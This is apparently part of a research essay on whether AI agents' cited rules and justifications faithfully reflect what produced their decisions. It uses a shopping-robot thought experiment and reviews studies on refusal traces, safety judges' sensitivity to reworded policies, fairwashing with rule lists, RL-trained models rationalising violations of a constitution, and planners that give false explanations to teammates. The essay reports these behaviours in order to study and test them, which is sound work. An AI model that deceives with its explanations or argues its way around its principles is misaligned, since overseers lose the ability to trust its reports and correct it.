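The two papers agree more than they seem to. An opening sentence usually falls within the first fifth of a trace, so in both papers the outcome often settles early. Their results about the first token don't conflict either. Ri and colleagues' classifier distinguishes between different requests, many of them clearly harmful or clearly harmless. If two traces for the same request begin with the same token, the hidden state at that token is the same, so the classifier must make the same prediction for both. It can do very well across thousands of requests and still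 be unable to predict which trace for a borderline request will end in refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured those differences between traces for the same request.

The most likely reading of both papers is that the prompt determines the model's decision on most requests, and that the beginning of the reasoning trace strongly influences the decision on the others. The papers differ on how much later reasoning adds. This is partly due to the choice of requests, since the gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B appeared in requests selected because the trace affected the decision.

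Neither paper tests whether the rule a model cites produced its decision. Both record whether the model refused, but not which policy it cited in its trace or what it would have done if it had cited another. If a model refused a request about identity theft, both studies would count the result the same way whether it cited a policy on fraud or one on medical advice.

A model's final answer may also depart from its reasoning trace. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a program that calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer meets a requirement, given its trace. In tests on two reasoning models, when the model decided in its trace to refuse, the program certified the final answer as risky in 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. When the model drafted secure code in its trace, the figures were 22% and 49%. In those risky cases, someone who read only the trace would have seen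 the model follow the security requirement and missed the violation in its answer.

### One policy in different words

Language models also apply rules to other agents. A safety judge is a model that reads a written policy and a record of what an agent did, then gives a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" with a short rationale. If the verdict depends on the policy's content, it should stay the same when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning.

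Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with a policy of six rules. They reworded it by rearranging the grammar, by substituting synonyms or by moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version was equivalent to the original. Because a judge may also change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt again, Weng and colleagues subtracted this background rate:

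excess changes = changes after rewording − changes on rerunning the same prompt.

Among four small commercial judges, rearranging the policy's grammar produced the largest excess, 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. For the other three, moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect, up to 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Averaged over the three kinds of rewording, the excess ranged from 1.1% to 7.6%, and only the lowest figure, for GPT-5.4-mini, was indistinguishable from zero. The judges did respond to the policy's content, since replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

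Some of the synonyms are debatable. In the paper's example, a rule against sharing "private information without verified authorization" becomes a rule against disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". An employer might authorise a disclosure that the person concerned never consented to, so a careful judge could reach different verdicts under the two rules. A change of verdict is harder to defend when only the position of an exception has changed.

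A model's rationale can change along with its verdict. In one case, an agent had taken health information from a public website and republished it on a blog. When Weng and colleagues rearranged only the policy's grammar, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged this safe, describing it as harmless paraphrasing for educational purposes. When they used synonyms instead, it judged the same conduct unsafe, saying the agent had posted copyrighted material without checking that it was allowed to. When they put the exceptions first, it again judged the conduct unsafe but cited a policy against sharing private or confidential information, even though the information came from a public page.

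Each of these rationales fits its verdict, and someone who saw only one of them would have little reason to suspect that the wording had mattered. But this is a single case, and Weng and colleagues did not measure how often the cited ground changes. The rationales may also be right about the rule, since the new wording could have led the judge to apply a different one. But they all omit the influence of the wording, so none of them would meet the requirement that an explanation identify every causally important factor.

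OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, did better. It changed its verdict slightly less often after a rewording than when it received the same prompt again, an excess of −0.8%. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31% of its changes occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewording. But that percentage isn't adjusted for the background rate, and with no excess overall, chance may explain most of those changes. This is only one model on 200 cases, but it is a good reason not to assume that the results for small models hold for the best ones. The legal and refusal studies used only models with public weights, because their methods require access to hidden states or the ability to continue from an edited trace.

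Another check is to grade the rationale. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a scoring scheme for models that screen inputs against a policy. Its reasoning score is based 40% on whether the conclusion follows from the analysis, 35% on whether the reasoning identifies the detail that decides the case, and 25% on whether it applies only rules in the policy. The rationale about private information would probably lose marks under this scheme. But a grader compares the rationale with the policy and the input, not with the computation that produced the verdict, so a convincing rationale written after the fact could get full marks.

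### Models that report their own weights

Some reports that models give about themselves are accurate enough to be useful. Researchers need to know the right answer to check such a report, so Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, to give each attribute of the options a particular weight when making choices. In a choice between flats, for instance, size might count twice as much as the view. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute.

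Plunkett and colleagues first estimated the weights the models were using from the choices they made. These estimates closely matched the weights from training, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then compared the estimates with the weights the models reported, and found correlations of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on examples of accurate reports improved this match further.

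The main strength of the experiment is that the preferences were new, so the models couldn't have guessed these answers from what people usually care about. If the shopping robot reports that it doesn't steal, it may be repeating what shoppers are supposed to say. A report that matches an unusual preference is much harder to explain that way.

A correlation of 0.54 still leaves room for many errors. If the weights follow a bell curve, the reports put two randomly chosen weights in the right order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Robots B and C both gave the ban on theft a weight of 0.4 but gave different weights to the presence of staff, so an owner who wanted to know whether the ban was necessary would have to compare its weight with the others. Reports of this quality would often get that comparison wrong.

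The models also answered a direct question about their weights, which is different from citing a rule to defend a single decision. A model might report its general preferences fairly accurately and still give the wrong reason for leaving the watch on a particular day. But the experiment does show that models' reports about their own decisions are sometimes more than plausible talk.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its internal representations and mechanisms, and whether it has privileged access to them, meaning that it can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. Without privileged access, the robot's sentence about stealing would deserve no more trust as an explanation than the same sentence from a well-trained observer.

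### Credit for an explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers too easily credit language models with explaining human decisions. The paper's distinctions are also useful when a model explains its own decisions. Wang separates predicting a decision, generating a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Correct predictions are evidence that a model has captured patterns in what people choose, and readers' judgements can be evidence that a rationale is coherent. Even together, these are not evidence that the rationale identifies what produced the decision, because a model could predict well and then write a persuasive rationale without identifying it.

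Wang therefore asks anyone who claims to have explained a decision to meet four requirements:

- State what the explanation is about, for example a preference, a rule or the information that the person used.
- Show that the evidence would come out differently for a system that only predicts and narrates.
- Choose a test that suits the claim. A claim about attention might call for eye-tracking, and a claim about a rule for cases where that rule and its rivals lead to different choices.
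- Limit the claim to the tasks and people that the test covered.

Wang agrees that a plausible rationale can be useful without being an explanation, for instance as a source of hypotheses to test. Wang objects only to claiming more for a rationale than the evidence supports.

Suppose a language model in the shop leaves the watch and says that taking it would be stealing. The ban on theft may have kept it from taking the watch. Or it may have left the watch because shoppers in its training data usually leave what they can't pay for, and then generated the sentence about stealing because it sounds right. Either way, it brings home the same glasses and gives the same justification. To find out which explanation is right, the model's owner could tell it that the shop is giving its watches away today. A model that applies the ban should now take the watch, because that would no longer be theft,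 while one that imitates shoppers may well leave it and cite the ban again. The owner could also avoid the question by having a solver make the decision and letting the model put it into words. Without such a safeguard, a model that someone had trained to act against its own principles could go on citing them.

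## How an unfaithful justification conceals a mistaken rule

An agent can cite one rule and follow another without doing any harm, as long as both lead to the same actions. But when the rule it follows is wrong and the one it cites is right, people who hear its justification have no reason to look for a mistake.

### Staff in every demonstration

Suppose nobody has given the shopping robot a rule about theft, and it has to infer one by watching people shop. Every demonstration takes place during opening hours, with staff on the shop floor, and no shopper leaves with anything unpaid. The robot infers this rule:

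⟨o⟩ G ¬(staff ∧ leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

The robot's formula means "never leave with an unpaid item while staff are present". Several formulas often fit the same demonstrations, and here a plain ban on theft fits just as well. A learning program that favored short formulas would have selected the plain ban, but this robot's program selected the narrower rule because it favors the formula that forbids least.

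The robot still has its weaker rule to bring home as many items as possible, and money for only one. We can again write the cost of each trip as a pair, with violations of the stronger rule first and items left behind second:

| What the robot does | Cost with staff present | Cost in an empty shop |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one item | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Takes nothing | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Buys one item, takes the other unpaid | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
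| Takes both unpaid | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

In a staffed shop this robot buys one item and leaves, as a robot with the plain ban would. In an empty shop its stronger rule forbids nothing, so either kind of theft beats an honest purchase. If the robot also has the small penalty for every action, it takes both items without paying, because paying for one would be an extra action.

The owner may not find out for a long time. If the robot finds the shop unattended on one trip in 200, it has a 78% chance of making 50 trips without stealing anything. When it does steal, no staff will be there to see it, although the owner might notice that the robot came home with both items and all of its money.

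### What the robot's answers give away

Suppose that, before the robot has ever been in an empty store, its owner asks what rules it follows. Kasenberg and colleagues' program states each rule in full, including any condition that isn't about the robot itself. If the designer has supplied the phrase "staff are present", the robot will answer that it must not leave the store while holding anything which it has not bought and while staff are present. The wording is clumsy, but most owners would ask why the rule mentions staff.

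Now suppose the manufacturer has replaced this program with a text generator that receives only a record of the trip. The record shows that the robot left the watch behind and could not have paid for it. The generator gives the most familiar reason for leaving something one can't pay for, which is that stealing is forbidden. It learned from what people say, so it supplies the rule the robot should have learned. The more accurately it reproduces human norms, the more reliably it will hide the robot's mistakes about them.

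Even the faithful program reveals the mistake only after a follow-up question. When the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, it mentions only "more important rules", as it would with the plain ban. It mentions the staff only when the user asks which rules the robot would have broken, because it then has to state the whole rule.

The evidence the program already computes for the imagined theft would include the presence of staff when the robot left. Kasenberg and colleagues mention that their interface doesn't use this evidence in its answers, though it could for a user who wanted more proof. So an owner who is satisfied with the first answer learns no more about the rule than one who heard the text generator's answer.

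### When "bought" means the wrong thing

A robot can also have the right rule, cite it faithfully and still steal. The planner works with the shop through a labelling function L, which maps each state s of the shop to the set L(s) of predicates that count as true in it, such as holding(glasses) or bought(watch). The automata for the rules respond to these labels.

Suppose the robot has the plain ban on theft, but its labelling function counts an item as bought once the till beeps. The till beeps whenever it scans an item, whether or not anyone pays. The robot scans both items, pays only for the glasses and leaves with both. By its own labels the trip scores (0, 0), when it should score (1, 0).

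The owner can't discover this by asking the robot about its rules or its actions. If asked what rules it follows, the robot correctly states the ban on theft. If asked what it did, it answers that it bought both items, so it has no broken rules to report. Asking for evidence doesn't help either, because Kasenberg and colleagues define a fact as true of a state if the labelling function assigns it to that state. The evidence that the robot bought the watch would be the label bought(watch), which is itself in doubt.

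All these answers are faithful, since the labels did produce the decision. The algorithm assumes that the agent fully understands its own trajectory, but here it doesn't. When the robot had the wrong prices in its model, an owner who knew about the sale could object to its answer. But an owner who hears that the robot bought the watch has no grounds for objecting without evidence from outside the robot, such as a receipt.

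### A weight that nobody hears

The robot's list of rules also leaves out their weights and priorities. Suppose a designer gives both rules the same priority, with a weight of 5 for each stolen item and 1 for each item left behind.

In the shop with the glasses and the watch, stealing a second item would add 5 to the robot's penalty and remove only 1, so the robot doesn't steal it. When the owner asks why stealing would have been worse, the robot answers that leaving with the unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. The answer is faithful to the comparison the robot made, and the ban is worded correctly, but the same robot would steal a trolley that let it carry home six more paid items.

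In general, if such a robot refuses to steal one item when the theft would let it bring home k more, its owner can conclude only that

weight of a theft ≥ k × weight of an item left behind.

With only the glasses and the watch for sale, k is 1, so the robot's honesty is consistent with a weight of either 5 or 5,000. No number of refusals could prove that the ban has strict priority, because a larger k might always outweigh it. The phrase "more important rules" suggests a fixed ranking, which makes this harder to notice. The program could easily print the weights next to the rules, but the owner would still have to work out what a weight of 5 implies in a larger shop.

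### Acceptable rules for unacceptable decisions

These errors are invented, but researchers have shown on real data how easily an acceptable rule can be presented in place of a decision procedure that few people would accept. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a company whose opaque model treats some group unfairly. When the people affected demand an explanation, the company looks for a short list of if-then rules that matches its decisions about them but seems fairer, and presents the list as its reasoning.

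They measure unfairness as the difference between the shares of two groups that receive the favourable decision. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK.

Here disagreement is the share of decisions on which the list differs from the opaque model, and K is the number of rules. The constant β sets how much fairness counts, and λ is the penalty for each extra rule. The program returns many lists, so the company can choose the most convenient one.

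Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on US census data, where the opaque model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and on criminal records from Florida, where it predicted who would reoffend within two years. In each case they kept only the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, then took the one with the highest fidelity:

| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the opaque model | 0.13 (gender) | 0.17 (race) |
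| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |

They also ran a tool that ranks attributes by their influence on a model's decisions. Gender ranked second in the income model and last in the rule list. For reoffending, race ranked fifth in the model and thirteenth in the rule list.

The second list disguises the model poorly. It disagrees with the model on a quarter of the decisions, so an auditor who measured its fidelity would have grounds to reject it. Explaining one decision at a time is much easier, because the rules then have to give the right result for only one person. The census data contained 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and whose closest matches it had treated unequally by gender. With the largest value of β, LaundryML found a list for every one of them that gave the same decision and showed no unfairness among similar people.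 A robot that cites a rule for leaving one watch has an equally easy task, because its rule also has to fit only one decision.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations mislead people who know the subject. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use when it helps judges decide on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They fitted three explanations to it, all with a fidelity of at least 97%. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

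| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two the students wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten students, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. The students trusted the misleading explanations even though the instructions had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

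Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In their proof, two facts x₁ and x₂ always have the same value. The model decides based on whether x₂ ≥ 0, though it shouldn't use x₂, and the explanation cites x₁ ≥ 0 instead. Because the values are equal, the explanation always matches the model's decision. Similarly, "never steal" has perfect fidelity to the robot's mistaken rule as long as staff are always present.

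Follow-up questions seem to help here too. Lakkaraju and Bastani let another six students explore the bail model with a tool that could show how it treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate how much the questions helped, but the result fits the robot's dialogue, where the mistake emerges only when the user asks further questions.

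A true explanation can still mislead. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that prefers customers from one demographic group. The bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, rather than that a member of the preferred group would have got it. Both statements can be true of the same decision, and the bank chooses the one that hides its preference.

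### Arguing for what training rewarded

In these cases the cited rule at least matches most of the decisions, but a language model can also cite a principle while breaking it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five settings. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests in one setting, and for always recommending one kind of option, such as an immediate payoff over a larger one later, in the others. They then prompted the trained models with a "constitution", a set of principles that called for the opposite behaviour, and had them reason through it before answering.

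The models followed the constitution less as training went on. They argued that what they were about to do was consistent with its principles, and rarely rejected those principles openly. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner starts with a conclusion, emphasises what supports it and plays down the rest. One model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so lead to change. Another was instructed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate payoff. It remarked that "I may not even need it in a year" and justified the recommendation with a strained reading of a principle about helpfulness.

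A shopping robot with this kind of training might reason that the ban on theft exists to protect the shop's income, that the shop is about to close down and throw out its stock, and that taking the watch is therefore not really stealing. The robot has cited the rule and discussed its purpose, but the rule never counted against taking the watch, so the citation fails the third condition for citing a rule.

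Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness. A faithful account of an agent's reasoning can still hide where the conclusion came from. The robot's argument could be an accurate record of how it came to take the watch and still be a bad argument. The record would not show that the robot accepted such a weak argument because its training had rewarded it for bringing things home.

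A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers scored 50 of the same examples, and the two sets of scores matched exactly on 27 and were within one point on 46, so the ratings seem reasonably sound. The main weakness is that Howe and Carroll trained only one small model and ran each experiment once. In four of the five settings, the prompt also asked the model which answer it thought was right before it considered the principles, which could easily lead it to make the principles fit that answer. With a stricter prompt the models complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell during training. Howe and Carroll also acknowledge that their setup is extreme, because every training example contradicts the later instructions.

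### Planners that misreport what they know

An exact planner can also misreport its reasons if its designers allow it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) observes that people often find a plan strange because their model of the situation differs from the planner's. It defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the listener's model that make the plan look optimal to the listener too. The paper requires every correction to agree with the planner's own model, and points out that the planner could otherwise give explanations that are false according to that model.

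*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) shows why a planner might justify its plan with a false statement. Two rescuers are searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a long way round because rubble blocks several passages. The other, who has only the original map, sees a direct route through a door on the left and asks why the first didn't take it. No single pile of rubble explains the detour, so an honest answer has to list them all. The false statement that the door on the left is blocked would be enough by itself. If the first rescuer is a robot programmed to find the shortest explanation that works, it will choose the lie. This can happen even when the robot's goals are exactly what its designers intended and nobody wishes the team harm.

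Chakraborti and Kambhampati don't claim that such lies are acceptable, but they describe circumstances in which the lies might be. The machine may know much more than its human partner, communication may be difficult, and lives may depend on the result. They compare the machine to a doctor who keeps the truth from a patient for the patient's own good. Medical ethics permits placebos only in rare cases, where the condition often responds to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. They also see limits to the comparison. Deception gradually destroys the trust it depends on, and a doctor deceives a patient to restore the patient's independence, which people's relationships with machines generally don't aim to do.

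In an online survey, 147 people were asked to imagine themselves in the rescue. They were split over misleading a teammate, and most leaned clearly one way or the other. They were most tolerant when the teammate was a robot. They were also asked about giving the explanation that two sections of the floor were not connected, which was true but had played no part in the planning. When both rescuers were human, only 15% objected to this explanation and more than half approved. Many people therefore seem not to mind an unfaithful explanation as long as it is true.

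That attitude is reasonable if the listener only wants to know why the rescuer took the long way round, but less so if the listener will use the explanation for something else. A rescuer who believes that the door is blocked won't try it later when she needs a quick way out, so the planner would have to foresee every use she might make of the false belief. Later uses are the reason for citing a rule, because the owner relies on it to decide where the robot can go unsupervised.

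### Concealment that nobody intended

The company that picks a flattering list of rules and the designers who let a planner invent a blocked door both deliberately conceal a true account they could have given. But the text generator in the shop never received the robot's rule about staff, so it can't have left the staff out deliberately.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reserves the word "lie" for information that the agent knows to be false. A broader definition could include every reconstructed explanation, because it describes a model that the agent never used to decide. It could also count a shortened explanation as a lie by omission, since it may rely on the listener's false beliefs. By the book's standard, neither the text generator nor the robot that misunderstands the till is lying, but their owners are still as badly informed as the company's customers.

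Trained language models are harder to classify. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models that were trained with reinforcement learning to persuade and that made up facts while doing so. The researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, both outside the conversation and in the role of persuader. As training went on, the models recognised fewer of these claims as false. The paper concludes that some of the fabrication was deception and some came from models that no longer recognised the claims as false. Howe and Carroll's experiments are also hard to classify, because they rewarded the models for their answers and never for giving misleading reasons.

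Whether the concealment is deliberate affects how an outsider could uncover it. The company still has its opaque model and the planner still has its list of blocked passages, so an auditor allowed to inspect them can find the true account. But the company can prepare for the audit, as LaundryML does by optimising the fairness measure that the auditor will use. Nobody prepares the text generator for an audit in this way. Its mistake survives because the true rule is in one program, the sentence comes from another, and nobody has compared them.

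An unfaithful justification can still be convincing. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The trial concerned claims about the world, not an agent's account of its own decisions, but it gives little reason to hope that listeners will notice when a justification is false.

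### What the sentence predicts

One could reply that the faithfulness of a citation matters less than it seems, because even an unfaithful citation commits the agent to predictions, as a fitted rule does. If the robot left the watch because stealing is forbidden, it should also leave the watch when the staff have gone home, and the owner can check this without knowing how the robot decides.

In preliminary experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues found that their invented explanations, which were lists of rules, tended to match the model less well for new people than for the group that had complained. They conclude that a list made for one group may not work as well if more people join the complaint, and they suggest looking for ways to detect invented explanations. But the difference was small, and a company could fit a new list to the larger group.

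The reply is correct about what the sentence implies, but only a trip to an empty shop would test that implication, and an owner who believes the sentence has little reason to arrange the trip. Some citations, such as "more important rules", also predict almost nothing.

A text generator's output also doesn't have to be consistent with its earlier output. After the robot takes the watch from an empty shop, the generator might produce the explanation that the watch was a free sample. The generator's first sentence is evidence against the robot only if someone has kept it and compares it with what the robot did later. Unless the owner set up the empty shop as a test, that comparison comes after a theft. The owner of the robot that names the staff in its rule gets the same information before the robot has stolen anything.

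## Testing justifications and designing for faithful ones

An owner can test the robot's justification before a theft happens. Researchers have proposed many ways to score an explanation's faithfulness as a single number, but they can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

### Three scores that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare ways of scoring explanations of a prediction model. An explanation may give every feature of the input a number for its importance, or it may just name a set R of important features. Let s(x) be the model's support for its output on the input x. Three common scores are:

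- Infidelity, the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random changes I to the input. Here φ is the list of importance numbers, and φ·I is the change in support that they predict. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency, s(x) − s(x with only R kept). Lower is better, because the named features should support the output by themselves.
- Comprehensiveness, s(x) − s(x with R removed). Higher is better, because the output should lose support without the named features.

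In the paper's example, the input has four features and the model's support is 20. Removing a single feature lowers the support by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two features left, the support is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, and 6 for features 3 and 4. With only features 1 and 4, it is 5. Three explanations each name the two features to which they give the highest numbers:

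| Importance numbers | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Here we compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time, so the first explanation gets a perfect infidelity score. But features 1 and 2 by themselves have a support of only 1, so the explanation gets the worst sufficiency score, 20 − 1 = 19. The second explanation has the best sufficiency score, and the third has the best comprehensiveness score. Any two of these scores rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

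Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here because the features interact. If the support were the sum of four separate contributions, a pair that contributed more would leave less for the other pair, and the two scores would always rank the pairs in the same order.

Shanklin and colleagues break every such score down into three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, what counts as agreement between the explanation and the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published scores in this form. In their view, the scores differ because the exact meaning of an explanation is unclear. Naming two features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The robot's sentence about stealing could likewise mean that the ban was necessary or that it was sufficient.

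The second choice matters a great deal for a cited rule. Robot C's rule against theft added 0.4 to its penalty for stealing without changing what it did, yet a score like comprehensiveness would give the citation some credit. A test of the citation should therefore check whether the action changes, not how far a number moves. The third choice matters too. For a ban, the worst result is more useful to an owner than the average, because an average over 1,000 situations can hide 20 thefts.

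### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their three choices to a case in which the law requires accurate reasons. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The reasons also help applicants see where they fell short and correct errors in their records.

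*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation that implements the act, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what a factor such as the age of a car has to do with credit. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

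It also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the stated reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. If the score leads to neither approval nor refusal and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. The same principle would suit a robot that combines a learned policy with a shield.

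Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's and records how much each switch raises the model's log-odds of default, a measure of how likely the applicant is to fail to repay. Because the effect of a switch can depend on which factors have already changed, the procedure averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

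Somebody has to choose the reference profile. Suppose an applicant has a ten-year credit history, people who were only just approved average eight years, and the reference has fifteen. Compared with this reference, her history counts against her, although it is longer than the average among people who were only just approved. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and she needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. One of the commentary's two example methods also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

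These are good arguments, but the law doesn't require that choice. The commentary's other example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, including those the lender refused.

Shanklin and colleagues find no settled answer for factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning that the applicant uses much of her available credit, raise the log-odds only when they occur together:

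| Factor | Effect on the log-odds | Share under the bank's procedure | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4, jointly with utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 4, jointly with history | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. If she needed to lower her log-odds by 6 to qualify, correcting both listed factors would not be enough, so the notice would lack what Arunkumar calls recourse validity.

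Ranking factors by the last column wouldn't always work either. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each would score zero, which is the usual problem with overdetermined decisions. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement. They ask anyone who uses the bank's ranking to explain why dividing joint effects among factors should decide which reasons an applicant hears. They leave the other two choices, what counts as agreement and how to combine results, for later work.

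The duty to give reasons has survived recent changes in US policy. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the bureau said that the duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. The second, CFPB (2023), dealt with lenders that pick a reason from the bureau's sample checklist even when none of them accurately describes the decision. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025 along with 65 other guidance documents, but its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025), did not dispute their content. Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports a similar "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. This may be a mistaken reference to Circular 2022-03, since Shanklin and colleagues, who consulted the regulation in June 2026, mention only the withdrawn circulars.

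In April 2026 the bureau also amended the regulation, effective 21 July. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the new rule removes the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, where a policy harms a protected group without intentionally treating its members differently. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notification duty and the ban on treating protected groups differently remain. The basis for a decision now matters more under the regulation than its effect on a group, which is another reason to want accurate notices.

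### Four tests for a cited rule

When the robot says it left the watch because stealing is forbidden, its owner can test the sentence in four ways.

The most direct test is to delete the rule and run the decision again. If the robot now takes the watch, the ban was necessary. If it still leaves the watch, there may have been another sufficient reason, so the owner should also remove the other possible reasons, one at a time and in combination. Ten possible reasons give 1,024 combinations, which is manageable for a fast planner. To test whether the ban was sufficient, the owner can keep it and remove every other possible reason.

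Lowering the rule's weight step by step shows how close a robot came to stealing. Of the earlier robots with a penalty w for theft, Robot A has w = 2 and would take the watch if w fell below 0.5. Robot B has w = 0.4 and would take it if w fell below 0.1. The rule was necessary in both cases, but Robot A's penalty was 1.5 above its threshold, while Robot B's was only 0.3 above.

This test requires access to the rules and a way to rerun the decision. Shanklin and colleagues analyse scores that keep the model fixed and vary only its input, so a test that alters the agent itself falls outside their analysis. Deleting a formula from a planner changes its decision procedure, whereas deleting a sentence from a language model's instructions changes only its input. The language model may also have learned in training that stealing is wrong. It would then leave the watch with or without the owner's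 instruction, and the test would miss the rule that produced the decision.

Changing the facts requires only a simulator or a shop where the owner can control the conditions. The ban on theft concerns payment, so if the till charges nothing for the watch, the robot should take it. The ban doesn't mention staff or alarms, so removing either should make no difference. The owner has to try both kinds of change, because a robot that refuses all watches would pass when the staff leave, and a robot that steals would pass when the watch is free. This test can expose a robot that responds to the wrong fact, but only if somebody thinks of changing that fact. With a language model, the owner should first repeat the unchanged case several times to see how often the answer varies by chance. The changes should also include some that alter what the rule requires, as the experiment with swapped legal authorities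 showed.

The owner can choose better cases by writing down rival rules that would explain the same behaviour. Suppose the robot has bought the glasses and has no money left:

| Possible rule | Ordinary shop | No staff | Watch is free but still has its alarm tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never steal | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Never steal while staff are present | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
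| Never set off the alarm | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Never pick up a watch | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The robot behaves the same way in the ordinary shop under all of these rules. The other two cases together are enough to check the robot's sentence, because only a robot with the plain ban leaves the watch when the staff have gone and takes it when it is free. The owner can't use these cases to tell the last two rules apart, but doesn't need to if the only question is whether the cited rule is the right one.

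One correct result in each case isn't enough for an agent that behaves unpredictably. To be 95% confident that it steals less than 1% of the time when no staff are present, an owner would need to see 299 such cases in a row without a theft. The result would apply only to shops like those in the test.

The remaining test is to check the log. A useful log is recorded at the moment of the decision and contains the rules in force, their weights and priorities, the agent's model of the shop, the options it compared and any action that a shield replaced. The log can show that somebody added a rule after the trip, or that the program examined an option only when the owner asked about it, which can happen with explanations read from a search tree. It can't show whether the facts in it are true.

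How much each test can establish depends on the agent:

| Agent | Delete or reweight the rule | Change facts, compare rival rules | Check the log | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
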